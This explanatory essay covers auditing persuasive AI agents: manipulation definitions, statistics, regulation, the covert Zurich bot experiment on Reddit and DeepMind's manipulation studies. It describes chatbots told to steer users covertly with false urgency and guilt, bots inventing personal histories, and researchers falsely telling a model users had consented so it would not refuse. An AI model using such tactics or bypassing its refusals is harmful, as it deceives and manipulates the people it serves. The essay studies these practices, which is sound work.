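# Auditing persuasive AI agents without exposing human subjects

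## What an audit of a persuasive agent has to show

A persuasive agent is an AI system that tries, in conversation, to change what someone believes or does, whether or not anyone told it to. Examples include a chatbot that sells insurance or canvasses for a candidate, and a general assistant that slips into pushing a view. An audit of such an agent checks how much it changes people's minds and by what means. The most direct method is to let the agent talk to people and measure the effects. But this causes exposure, meaning a person's contact with the agent's attempts at influence, whether or not the person knows about them. Audits exist to guard against exposure, so auditors have looked for ways to learn about an agent while exposing fewer people or better protecting those they do expose. Whether any of these methods is good enough depends on what the audit has to show.

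Suppose a bank puts a savings adviser on its website, a chatbot that runs on a language model. In the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers never see, the bank tells the adviser to steer them towards its own fund, which charges higher fees than its rivals, and to keep quiet about the instruction. A customer writes that she has 5,000 euros and asks where to put it. The adviser might set out fees and past returns and then recommend the fund. It might instead leave out the fees, falsely claim that the offer closes tonight, or ask her how she would feel if her children had to go without. Afterwards she rates the statement "the bank's fund is a good place for my savings" ten points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than she did before. An auditor needs the conversation to see which of these approaches the adviser used, and the ratings to see whether her opinion changed.

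Researchers have already built chatbots similar to this adviser. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask a chatbot for everyday advice, and for some of them the chatbot worked towards a hidden incentive. One question they could ask was whether to start investing. For that question, the incentive was commercial, and the study tested participants' belief that investing more money, even at high risk, is generally beneficial.

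### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. The study defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason. Deception is a form of manipulation in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is a separate category because it works by forcibly restricting the person's options.

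The savings adviser could use nearly all of these kinds of influence in one afternoon. Setting out the fees is rational persuasion, the remark about the children is manipulation, and the false deadline is deception. Freezing the customer's account until she bought the fund would be coercion, though a chatbot that can only talk has few means of coercing anyone. Akbulut and colleagues also treat nudging as a separate category. Nudging changes how the options are laid out, for example by listing the bank's fund first with its box already ticked.

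These definitions don't make clear that researchers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Shen and colleagues take one account from Daniel Susser's work on the ethics of technology, which defines manipulation as hidden influence in pursuit of an aim that the target has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. Akbulut and colleagues follow the philosopher Robert Noggle, who focuses on the target's reasoning and holds that manipulation leaves the target in a "faulty mental state". Shen and colleagues combine the two accounts. They score influence by how hidden it is, whether it exploits weaknesses and how closely it fits the individual, and they do not require all three to call it manipulation.

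The accounts mostly agree about the savings adviser, but they disagree on harder cases. Suppose a health chatbot truthfully tells a smoker what share of lifelong smokers die from smoking, and the figure frightens him into booking an appointment to get help with quitting. The chatbot hides neither the figure nor its reason for quoting it, so on the first account this is honest persuasion. On the second account, it depends on whether his fear is in proportion to the danger, since proportionate fear helps him give the fact the weight it deserves. Now suppose another chatbot warns a patient that a medicine doubles the risk of some disease, but leaves out that the risk rises from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000. This warning is also true, but the fear it causes is far out of proportion to the danger. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) explains the DeepMind research by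 contrasting a model that gives facts for a health decision with one that uses fear to pressure someone into an ill-informed choice. The contrast is clear enough at the extremes, but it doesn't obviously cover a frightening fact. An auditor who ticks "appeal to fear" for every alarming sentence will score the two chatbots alike.

Sincere flattery that helps is an even harder case. For a chatbot, the nearest thing to sincere praise is accurate praise that nobody stands to gain from. Suppose a customer has left her pension letters unopened for a year. The adviser tells her, truthfully, that she has managed well on a small income, and she opens them. On a strict reading of the second account, the praise bypassed her reasoning, because her good record with money is no reason to open the letters. On a looser reading, it eased a dread that had been interfering with her reasoning, and she now thinks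 better than before. The hidden-influence account raises a different question, which is whether the praise would still have worked if the adviser had added that it was praising her to get her to open the letters. If not, the influence depended in some way on her not seeing it.

If the flattery was manipulation, the sources disagree about whether it wronged her, given that she came out ahead. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation is always harmful *pro tanto*, meaning that the harm counts against the act even when other considerations outweigh it, because manipulation fails to respect the target's standing to deliberate for herself. Shen and colleagues leave the question open. They identify manipulation before evaluating it, and their study includes "prosocial" hidden incentives alongside harmful ones. They do recognize the danger of paternalism, since pushing everyone to save more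 may be good for a population and still override one customer's considered choice to spend. For them, how bad the manipulation is depends on how vulnerable the person is, whether she can reverse the step, and how much more power the influencer has. King's plain-language definition describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, which excludes the helpful flattery, although King is writing about the same research programme as Akbulut and colleagues.

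The account based on reasoning is the better starting point for an audit. A definition based only on concealment would excuse an adviser that openly bullies customers, and it would miss guilt, which can work even on people who recognize the tactic. So an auditor does best to define manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or impairing the target's reasoning, to record concealment separately, and to leave open whether manipulation is always wrong. The separate record matters if the savings adviser offers only accurate arguments for the fund but never mentions its instruction. The customer can still reason well, but she lacks the one fact that would have made her discount the advice.

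### Attempts and results

Efficacy is how much an agent changes people's beliefs or behaviour, compared with a control group that either does not meet the agent or meets a neutral version of it. Propensity is how often the agent attempts persuasion or uses manipulative cues, whatever the result. A manipulative cue is a recognisable tactic in the agent's text, such as inducing guilt or false urgency. If an AI savings adviser invents a deadline, that counts towards its propensity even if it sways no customers.

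Akbulut and colleagues tie this pair to two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, and they hold that it occurs whenever there is manipulation. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes the target's belief or behaviour and the change is bad for the target. They use the frequency of cues as a proxy for process harm and the measured change in participants as a proxy for outcome harm.

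Both stand-ins, counting cues and measuring changes in belief, are inexact. Counting cues requires a list of cues, and the example of the frightening statistic showed how such a list can be wrong. A measured change in belief is not necessarily harmful. If the customer moves towards the bank's fund after a fair comparison, and the fund suits her, the adviser has shown efficacy without harming anyone. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure *persuasive* efficacy for a related reason. The conversations contain honest arguments as well as manipulative ones, and the change in a participant's answer does not show which kind caused it.

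Propensity also depends on the agent's instructions. The DeepMind team tested its model under two kinds of prompt. Under "explicit steering", the prompt gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", the prompt gave the model the covert goal but did not direct it to use the cues, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. The rate under explicit steering indicates what someone with bad intentions could get out of the model, while the rate under non-explicit steering is closer to what a careless deployer would get. The bank's adviser resembles the non-explicit case, and an audit of it should report the rate under the bank's actual prompt.

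In studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues did not find that the frequency of manipulative cues consistently predicted whether manipulation succeeded. They say a strong association would make observable model behaviour a workable measure before release, in which case auditors could count cues in test conversations without involving people. Without that association, an audit of an agent's effects needs some evidence that comes, directly or indirectly, from people.

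### The size of an effect

The usual raw measurement is the belief shift, the change in a target's stated agreement with a claim, on a scale of 0 to 100, from before to after a conversation. A shift on its own does not measure the agent's influence. People change their answers because they have thought about the question for ten minutes, or because they picked up a fact along the way, or because they used the slider carelessly the first time. The control condition is there to catch all of this. The effect of the agent is the mean shift among people who talked to it, minus the mean shift among people in the control condition:

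$$\text{effect} = \text{mean}(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{agent}} - \text{mean}(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

The subtraction works only if the two groups would have shifted alike without the agent. Customers who choose to open a chat with the savings adviser are probably already thinking about moving their money, and they might have come to favor the fund anyway. Random assignment solves this problem by making the groups alike on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure. A difference in mean shifts larger than chance would produce is then due to the agent.

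The meaning of the number depends on the control. The DeepMind studies gave the control group static information cards instead of a conversation, and the selection of cards favoured one side, as the model did. Their comparison therefore shows what the conversation adds to one-sided reading, which may well be less than the total effect of the attempt to persuade. For the savings adviser, the most informative control would be the same chatbot without the hidden instruction about the fund. The difference between the two would then be the effect of that instruction, which is what the bank is responsible for.

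Say an auditor recruits 400 people and assigns 200 at random to each version. Agreement that the fund is a good choice rises by 9 points on average with the instructed adviser and by 4 points with the neutral one, so the effect is 5 points. Individual shifts vary a great deal, with a standard deviation of 22 points in each group. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far the estimate would wander from one repeat of the study to the next, is

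$$\sqrt{\frac{22^2}{200} + \frac{22^2}{200}} = 2.2$$

and the 95% interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 2.2, or about 0.7 to 9.3. (The method produces intervals that contain the true effect in 95 of 100 repeats.) The auditor can be fairly sure that the instruction does something. Whether it does next to nothing or moves people by nearly a tenth of the scale, the study leaves open.

A more precise estimate requires more people. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the group size, so halving the interval takes 800 people per group instead of 200, which means steering 800 people towards a worse fund. Estimating the effect to within one point either way would take about 3,700 people in each group. Enlarging only the control group helps a little without exposing more people, since its members never meet the instructed adviser. With 200 people exposed and 800 controls, the interval narrows from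 4.3 points either side to 3.4. But even with unlimited controls, halving the original interval would take 400 exposed people.

An average also doesn't show how the effect is spread across customers, which may be what a regulator cares about most. An average effect of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5 points or, much more worryingly, that one customer in ten moved by 50 and the rest not at all.

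### What the law and the companies require

The nearest thing to a legal test in the European Union is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if three conditions are met. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

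For the savings adviser, these conditions call for different kinds of evidence. Transcripts provide evidence about the technique. A randomised comparison is the cleanest way to test whether customers would otherwise have decided differently. But a slider from 0 to 100 records opinions, not the decisions the provision concerns. Akbulut and colleagues partly addressed this by following the belief questions with tasks in which participants committed to an action, in one of them with money.

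Significant harm is the hardest thing to show because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, no defensible experiment may inflict it. They therefore measure outcomes that fall well short of it. An auditor who stays within research ethics can show that the adviser gets people to put a few euros of study money in the wrong place, but must argue from there to what it would do to their savings. The words "reasonably likely" leave room for such an argument without specifying how strong it has to be. Small harms raise a further difficulty, because a loss that is minor for each customer can be large across a society. Akbulut and colleagues give this as another reason for measuring below the legal threshold.

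Article 5 applies to the bank as well as the model's developer, because it covers the use of a system as well as its sale. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary companion to the Act, is for developers. Its signatories are to assess their most capable models for systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The concern is strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. Akbulut and colleagues read both texts as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. That seems right for Article 5, but the Code also gives weight to whether people can detect the influence, as the hidden-influence account does.

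The companies' own frameworks instead cover what a model could do if misused. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026), sets a "critical capability level" for it, a threshold above which a model could pose severe risk unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches this level if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" among the people who talk to it in settings Google has identified as high-stakes, and if "additional expected harm at severe scale" could reasonably follow. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so this too is a causal claim that needs a baseline. The definition gives no figure for "substantially", so it is unclear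 whether a change of 5 points on a slider would qualify.

Google marks the level as exploratory and calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent". The same document has a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harms from chemical and biological weapons and from misaligned models, but no such tier for manipulation. An agent that cheats many savers out of modest sums could therefore fall below everything the framework tracks. Google does test for the upper level, partly on people. A DeepMind representative described a suite of evaluations with human participants to the news site Axios in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, with a section on independent external testing. In the report's summary, which the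 newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google lists the thresholds it cannot rule out the model approaching. They concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and stealth, but not manipulation.

OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. The first version, issued as a beta, rated persuasion on a scale from low to critical, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cut the tracked categories to three and dropped persuasion. In the announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating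 persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. In a harsher response, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that persuasion was no longer even a category for research.

The move changes what an auditor of an OpenAI model can test against. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (thezvi) describes a revised Model Spec that rests on five values, including being honest and transparent and facilitating human agency. These are standards of conduct, so an auditor can check transcripts against them. An adviser that invents a deadline fails whether or not anyone believes it. But the values don't specify how large an effect must be before the company has to act. The arrangement may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, though the rewrite was prompted by a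 model's cyber capabilities, not persuasion.

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025, thezvi complained that OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework, and added that similar frameworks at other laboratories had never included it. Google has since added it to its own.

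## Exposure, consent and the covert experiment on Reddit

An auditor could study how an agent changes minds in ordinary life by testing it on people without telling them. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich did this from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Accounts that ran on language models argued with members who took them for people. Most of the arguments for and against covert tests came up in the dispute that followed.

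### How the experiment worked

The researchers described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which they circulated anonymously. They measured success with the forum's own "delta" (∆), which a member who has posted an opinion can award to a comment that changed their view. A delta is a cruder measure than a belief shift on a scale of 0 to 100, because it records that someone said publicly that their view had changed, but not by how much or whether the change lasted.

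A language model first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing the groups by topic and readability. In the "generic" condition, the models writing the replies received only the post. In the "personalization" condition, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

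For each post, the models drafted 16 replies. A language model judged them in pairs, eliminating one each time until one was left. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The researchers said one of them read every comment before it was posted, to keep out anything harmful.

That check let through many fabricated claims. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers also told the model, in the prompt for guessing users' traits, that the users had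 given informed consent, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. No user had consented, and the researchers most likely included the claim because they feared the model would otherwise refuse.

### Counting the comments

Sources give different totals for the experiment. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The abstract instead reports that the bots commented on 1,061 posts, of which 478 were analysed after the researchers excluded those no longer on the forum. It also calls the experiment "still ongoing", so its figures probably predate the last comments. After the experiment became a scandal, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of 1,532 bot comments, made by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed this archive for persuasive tactics.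 It is unclear why the archive has 251 fewer comments than The Decoder reports, though removed accounts and deleted comments are obvious possible reasons.

The largest figure is the best starting point for estimating how many people encountered the bots, because a poster who deleted a thread may well have read the reply first. The estimate of how persuasive the bots were depends on the denominator. Dividing 137 deltas by 1,783 comments gives a success rate of just under 8%, whereas the rates in the abstract average about 15% across the three conditions. Dropping the deleted posts may explain part of the gap, and it would overstate the success rate if posters who found the replies unconvincing or irritating deleted their threads more often.

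The researchers themselves called the volume negligible. In *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Ho (2025) reports them saying that they started with 34 accounts and that 21 received "shadow bans" within two weeks, which hid their comments from everyone else. The other 13 averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, against 7,000 a day in the whole forum. That must be their combined output, since 10 to 15 a day over four months comes to between 1,200 and 1,800. The bots' comments were a tiny share of the forum's traffic but a much larger share of the replies to members whose posts the bots had picked.

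### Why the comparison with humans is weak

According to the abstract, the bots were three to six times as persuasive as humans. Their replies won deltas 18% of the time with personalization, 17% in the generic condition and 9% in the community-aligned one, against about 3% for ordinary commenters. But the experiment randomized only which kind of bot reply a post received, not whether a bot or a human replied, so confounding could affect the comparison with humans.

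The two groups of comments differ in many ways besides their authorship. The bots skipped posts about recent events, on which people may be harder to persuade. Each bot comment was the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure covers all direct replies, including hasty ones. The bots could also claim any life story that suited the argument, which an honest commenter cannot do. The researchers found that the bots' speed did not explain their advantage and that results were similar across topics and levels of readability. The personalized bots also outdid 98% of experienced members who had already earned at least 30 deltas, which partly addresses the worry about careless human replies. But experienced members choose which posts to answer, and because nobody recorded their reasons, no adjustment can correct for them.

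A better design would have kept the bots away from a random half of the eligible posts and compared how many posters in each half awarded a delta to anyone. This would have measured how many extra minds the bots changed, since some of the deltas they won might otherwise have gone to humans.

The properly randomised comparison drew much less attention. Personalised replies won deltas on 18.0% of posts (95% interval 13% to 25%), and generic replies on 16.8% (12% to 23%). Profiling people without their permission was one of the most invasive parts of the experiment, and it brought no detectable gain, though the intervals are too wide to rule out a modest one.

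### Disclosure and its aftermath

The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Their public post of 26 April, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), includes the reply from the faculty's ethics commission. The commission said it had investigated, had formally warned the principal investigator, and would coordinate with online communities before such studies in future. It said it had no legal power to block publication. In its view, suppressing the results would not be proportionate, because the project yielded "important insights" and the risks were minimal.

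Reddit took a harsher line. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and said the company had banned the accounts and would make formal legal demands. A spokesperson claimed, in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. The abstract uses the bots to warn about botnets that blend in unnoticed, citing the fact that no member ever raised a suspicion, although Reddit's own systems apparently did notice most of them.

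At first the researchers defended the study as important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They later offered a "full and deeply felt apology", decided not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data. Responsibility for the experiment remained in dispute. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, so the researchers are responsible. Yet the study's abstract cites approval by the university's ethics committee. At the time of the Swissinfo report, the university's internal inquiry and Reddit's demands were unresolved. Zurich's data protection commissioner had not opened a formal investigation, and first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals.

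### Consent and permitted deception

The Belmont Report, issued by a US national commission in 1979, is a founding text of research ethics. It derives informed consent from respect for persons and divides it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. People must be told what the study involves, understand it, and be free to refuse. The report allows researchers to withhold information only if doing so is truly necessary for the study, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for telling participants afterwards, where appropriate.

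Many studies deceive people within limits of this kind. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) misled participants about whether an AI was helping them with a task. A Swiss ethics committee had approved the deception, and participants were told the truth afterwards and could withdraw their consent. Some institutions are stricter. The experiment in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game* took place in a laboratory at ETH Zürich, another university in the same city, under policies that forbid any deception. Unlike participants in studies that use approved deception, the members of r/ChangeMyView had agreed only to argue with strangers, not to be in a study.

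Regulators sometimes allow research without any consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne et al., 2025) sets out the conditions for such a waiver in a 2009 version of the US federal rules. The research must carry no more than minimal risk, must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and must be impracticable without the waiver. Participants should also receive further information afterwards where appropriate. These rules did not bind the team in Zurich, but they are a useful test of its experiment. The researchers argued that prior consent was impractical, which is true almost by definition for a covert test of individual members. They could have asked the moderators in one message, though. The moderators say they would have refused, but a likely refusal does not make it impracticable to ask.

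Ethics boards exist so that researchers do not decide these questions alone. In April 2024 the Zurich committee received an application for four studies on reducing political polarisation, only one of which involved bots. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers broke those rules and told participants nothing until they had collected the data. The committee could not stop them because its opinions are only recommendations. The moderators also say that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. If that is right, no ethics board reviewed the experiment as it was run.

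### The defence

The defence of the experiment is that the researchers were right to go ahead without consent because society needs to understand how well AI persuades people in real life, and studying people who know they are being observed does not show this. On this view, the harm to each person was minimal, and no less intrusive design would have answered the question.

Few people dispute that the subject is important. The moderators objected that the experiment showed nothing new, and Dominique Sprumont, who heads a cantonal research ethics commission in Switzerland, called its scientific quality "more than dubious". The best reply is that earlier experiments had often used paid volunteers in artificial settings, and somebody had to find out whether their results carry over to real ones. That is a good reason to run a field study that can answer the question, but a weaker reason to run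 this one, because its main claim rested on a comparison without random assignment.

The researchers argued that experiments with consent cannot capture how people behave when "unaware of persuasive attempts", but people can consent to a study without knowing which part of it is fake. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) showed people who had agreed to evaluate an AI assistant for Reddit a fully simulated thread that they believed was live, and nothing they typed reached the real site. A defender of the Reddit experiment can fairly answer that such people still know they are in a study, and that they care less about a thread someone hands them than about an opinion they chose to post. But this objection is weaker on r/ChangeMyView, where the rules require every direct reply to challenge the poster's view, so members know that others are trying to persuade them. They were unaware only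 that a machine was writing some of the replies and had invented a personal history for itself.

The ethics commission supported the claim that the harm was minimal, but Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, rejected it. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, she calls the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen and points to the members' reactions as evidence of harm. One moderator told Ho that he felt violated. For many members, the distress probably came from the disclosure rather than the comments. But the researchers owed them that disclosure, so the distress it would foreseeably cause should count among the harms of the design. No one measured how the comments themselves affected people over time, and even mild exposure can affect beliefs. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment in which merely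 asking people about conspiracy theories in a survey raised belief in them by 3%.

Counting harm person by person also misses the harm to the forum itself. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. Independent Tech Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) adds harm to the marginalised groups that the bots impersonated and to public trust in science. Some of the researchers' sympathisers answered that trust in Reddit was already misplaced because the site is full of bots, but even if it is, adding more did not help.

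The remaining claim is that no gentler design would have worked. In medical challenge trials, where doctors deliberately infect volunteers, Sen and colleagues note that researchers must verify that no other method can give equivalent results and document failed attempts to use one. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. Later studies show that researchers can also test persuasion with consent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) randomly assigned consenting people to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic, a comparison that the Reddit experiment lacked. Researchers can obtain consent even when the AI argues for falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew that they were talking to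 an AI and had read a warning that what they saw might be inaccurate. Those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory received corrections before they left.

None of these studies measures what a hidden bot achieves among people who do not know they are in a study. If only that question matters, the defence is right that no gentler design fully answers it. But a forum's members could agree in advance that they may meet an undisclosed AI in the coming months. Those who agreed would not be typical and might stay on their guard for a while, but they would behave much more as they ordinarily do than people in a laboratory session.

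Even if all of these premises held, the conclusion would follow only if researchers may also overrule a community that would have said no. The researchers told the moderators that the study was crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules", but importance alone does not justify overruling the community. A company that wanted to test its sales bot on a forum for cancer patients could make much the same claims about realism, small harms and the lack of alternatives.

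### Who counts as exposed

Anyone who reads a bot's comment should count as exposed to it, even if the bot was replying to someone else. Suppose Anna posts that cities should ban private cars, a bot replies with an invented story about driving its disabled brother to hospital, and Ben, who never comments, reads the exchange. The story can influence Ben in the same way as Anna, and he is in some respects worse off, because the researchers don't know he exists and cannot tell him later that the story was invented. Medical researchers have to keep a pathogen from spreading beyond their volunteers, but researchers who post a public comment cannot control who reads it. The number of comments an agent posts on a public forum is therefore a poor measure of how many people it reached. A private chat, such as a customer's conversation with a bank's savings adviser, exposes only one person.

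A forum's moderators can agree to an experiment and lift the ban on bots, and they can judge better than an outsider what the community would tolerate. But they cannot consent for individual members, any more than a head teacher who lets researchers into a school can consent for each pupil. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that the usual rules centre on the individual and may need to add consultation with the community. The Zurich committee's promise to coordinate with communities in future covers only consultation, not individual consent. A notice at the top of the forum, saying that some accounts will be AI this month and letting members opt out, would go further. It would not reduce the exposure of members who stayed, but it would give them some say in it.

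The last case is the user who would have met the agent anyway. If the bank already runs its savings adviser and an auditor reads the saved conversations, the audit has not added to the customers' exposure. If the auditor persuades the bank to give a random half of its customers a neutral adviser for a month, the audit reduces exposure. But an auditor who already has good evidence that the adviser invents deadlines, and lets it run for another month to get a more precise estimate, shares responsibility for that month. The argument that Reddit was full of bots does not put the Zurich experiment in this category. Anna might well have met some bot that winter, but she would not have met these if the researchers had not put them there.

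## Measuring the effect on people who agree to take part

The best evidence of how much an agent changes minds comes from studies that randomly assign consenting participants to the agent or a control condition. Random assignment removes the confounding that weakened the comparison with humans on Reddit, and consent removes the main ethical objection to the Reddit experiment. Other ways of auditing an agent need to be checked against results like these. If a panel of simulated customers suggests that a savings adviser has no effect, only a measurement on real customers can show whether the panel is right. But a study with consent still exposes people to influence, and research ethics limits how much harm it may do.

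### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. They recruited 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India through crowd-working platforms. For each topic, about a third of the participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro when it had been told to use manipulative cues (explicit steering), another third talked to it without that instruction (non-explicit steering), and the rest read the one-sided cards.

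The finance task resembles a conversation with the savings adviser. Participants split an imaginary £1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. They then talked to the model, which argued for one fund, and split the sum again. Next, the researchers asked participants whether they would stake a £1 bonus on the strategy. They also asked for a commitment in principle, which was whether participants would like to discuss the strategy with a professional adviser for their own finances. In the health studies, participants chose between two food supplements, and could then ask to consult a health adviser or give up part of a bonus for a few days' supply. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a non-profit. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the non-profits.

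The researchers recorded beliefs on a scale of 0 to 100 and converted them into two yes-or-no outcomes. A participant who started on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal counted as "flipped" if they crossed 50. A participant who already leaned towards the goal, or started at exactly 50, counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the goal's end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

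The results are odds ratios. Among people who initially favoured the other fund, 153 of 435 card readers flipped (35%), compared with 327 of 502 people who talked to the explicitly steered model (65%). The odds of flipping were 153 to 282 for card readers and 327 to 175 for those who talked to the model, so the odds ratio is 3.44. People who talked to the model were a little under twice as likely to flip, not 3.44 times as likely.

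| Odds ratio against cards (explicit / non-explicit steering) | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model changed beliefs about investments the most, and it changed behaviour less than belief. Among the behavioural results, only those for signing the petition and staking the investment bonus have 95% intervals that exclude 1, which would mean no difference. About 62% of people staked some of the bonus after talking to the explicitly steered model, compared with 52% of those who read a card.

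Much of the difference between health and the other subjects lies in the cards, although King summarises it by saying that the AI was least effective at manipulating people on health. In health, 58% of the card readers who could strengthen their belief did so, against only 17% in finance. The explicitly steered model strengthened the beliefs of 59% in health and 49% in finance, so on this outcome it did at least as well in health but was compared with a higher baseline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the health cards more convincing because they read like reviews from a focus group. The model may also have been weaker in health, since participants rated it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive there, and it flipped fewer of them than in finance. An auditor who compares agents across subjects should therefore report the raw percentages next to the ratios.

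Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States on 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other on 5 of 12. In health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves, with or without money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons pool all the conditions, including the card readers, so they don't show that the model itself influences people more in one country than in another. To test that, the researchers would have to compare the gap between model and cards in each country. The comparisons do show that people in different countries respond differently to the whole exercise, which is a good reason to test an agent where it will be used.

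### Manipulative cues and success

In the policy studies, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, yet the two versions did not differ detectably on any of the four outcomes. This result is the main evidence for the finding that more manipulation does not reliably mean more success.

The evidence is less clear in the other subjects. Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs than non-explicit steering in finance and did better on both belief outcomes in health. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had validated the language model that did the counting, so nobody knows how much cues explain those differences.

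Results for single cues were also mixed. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position if their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to if the conversations contained attacks on another group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These correlations are weak evidence about the cues' effects, because the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested or assign the cues at random. A model may well appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, in which case guilt would be correlated with failure without causing it. To find out whether a false deadline works, an auditor would have to compare two versions of the savings adviser that differ only in the deadline.

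### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measures the whole effect of a conversation, not just what it adds to one-sided cards, because its control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The study, first published in June 2026 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the University of Oxford and other institutions, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again.

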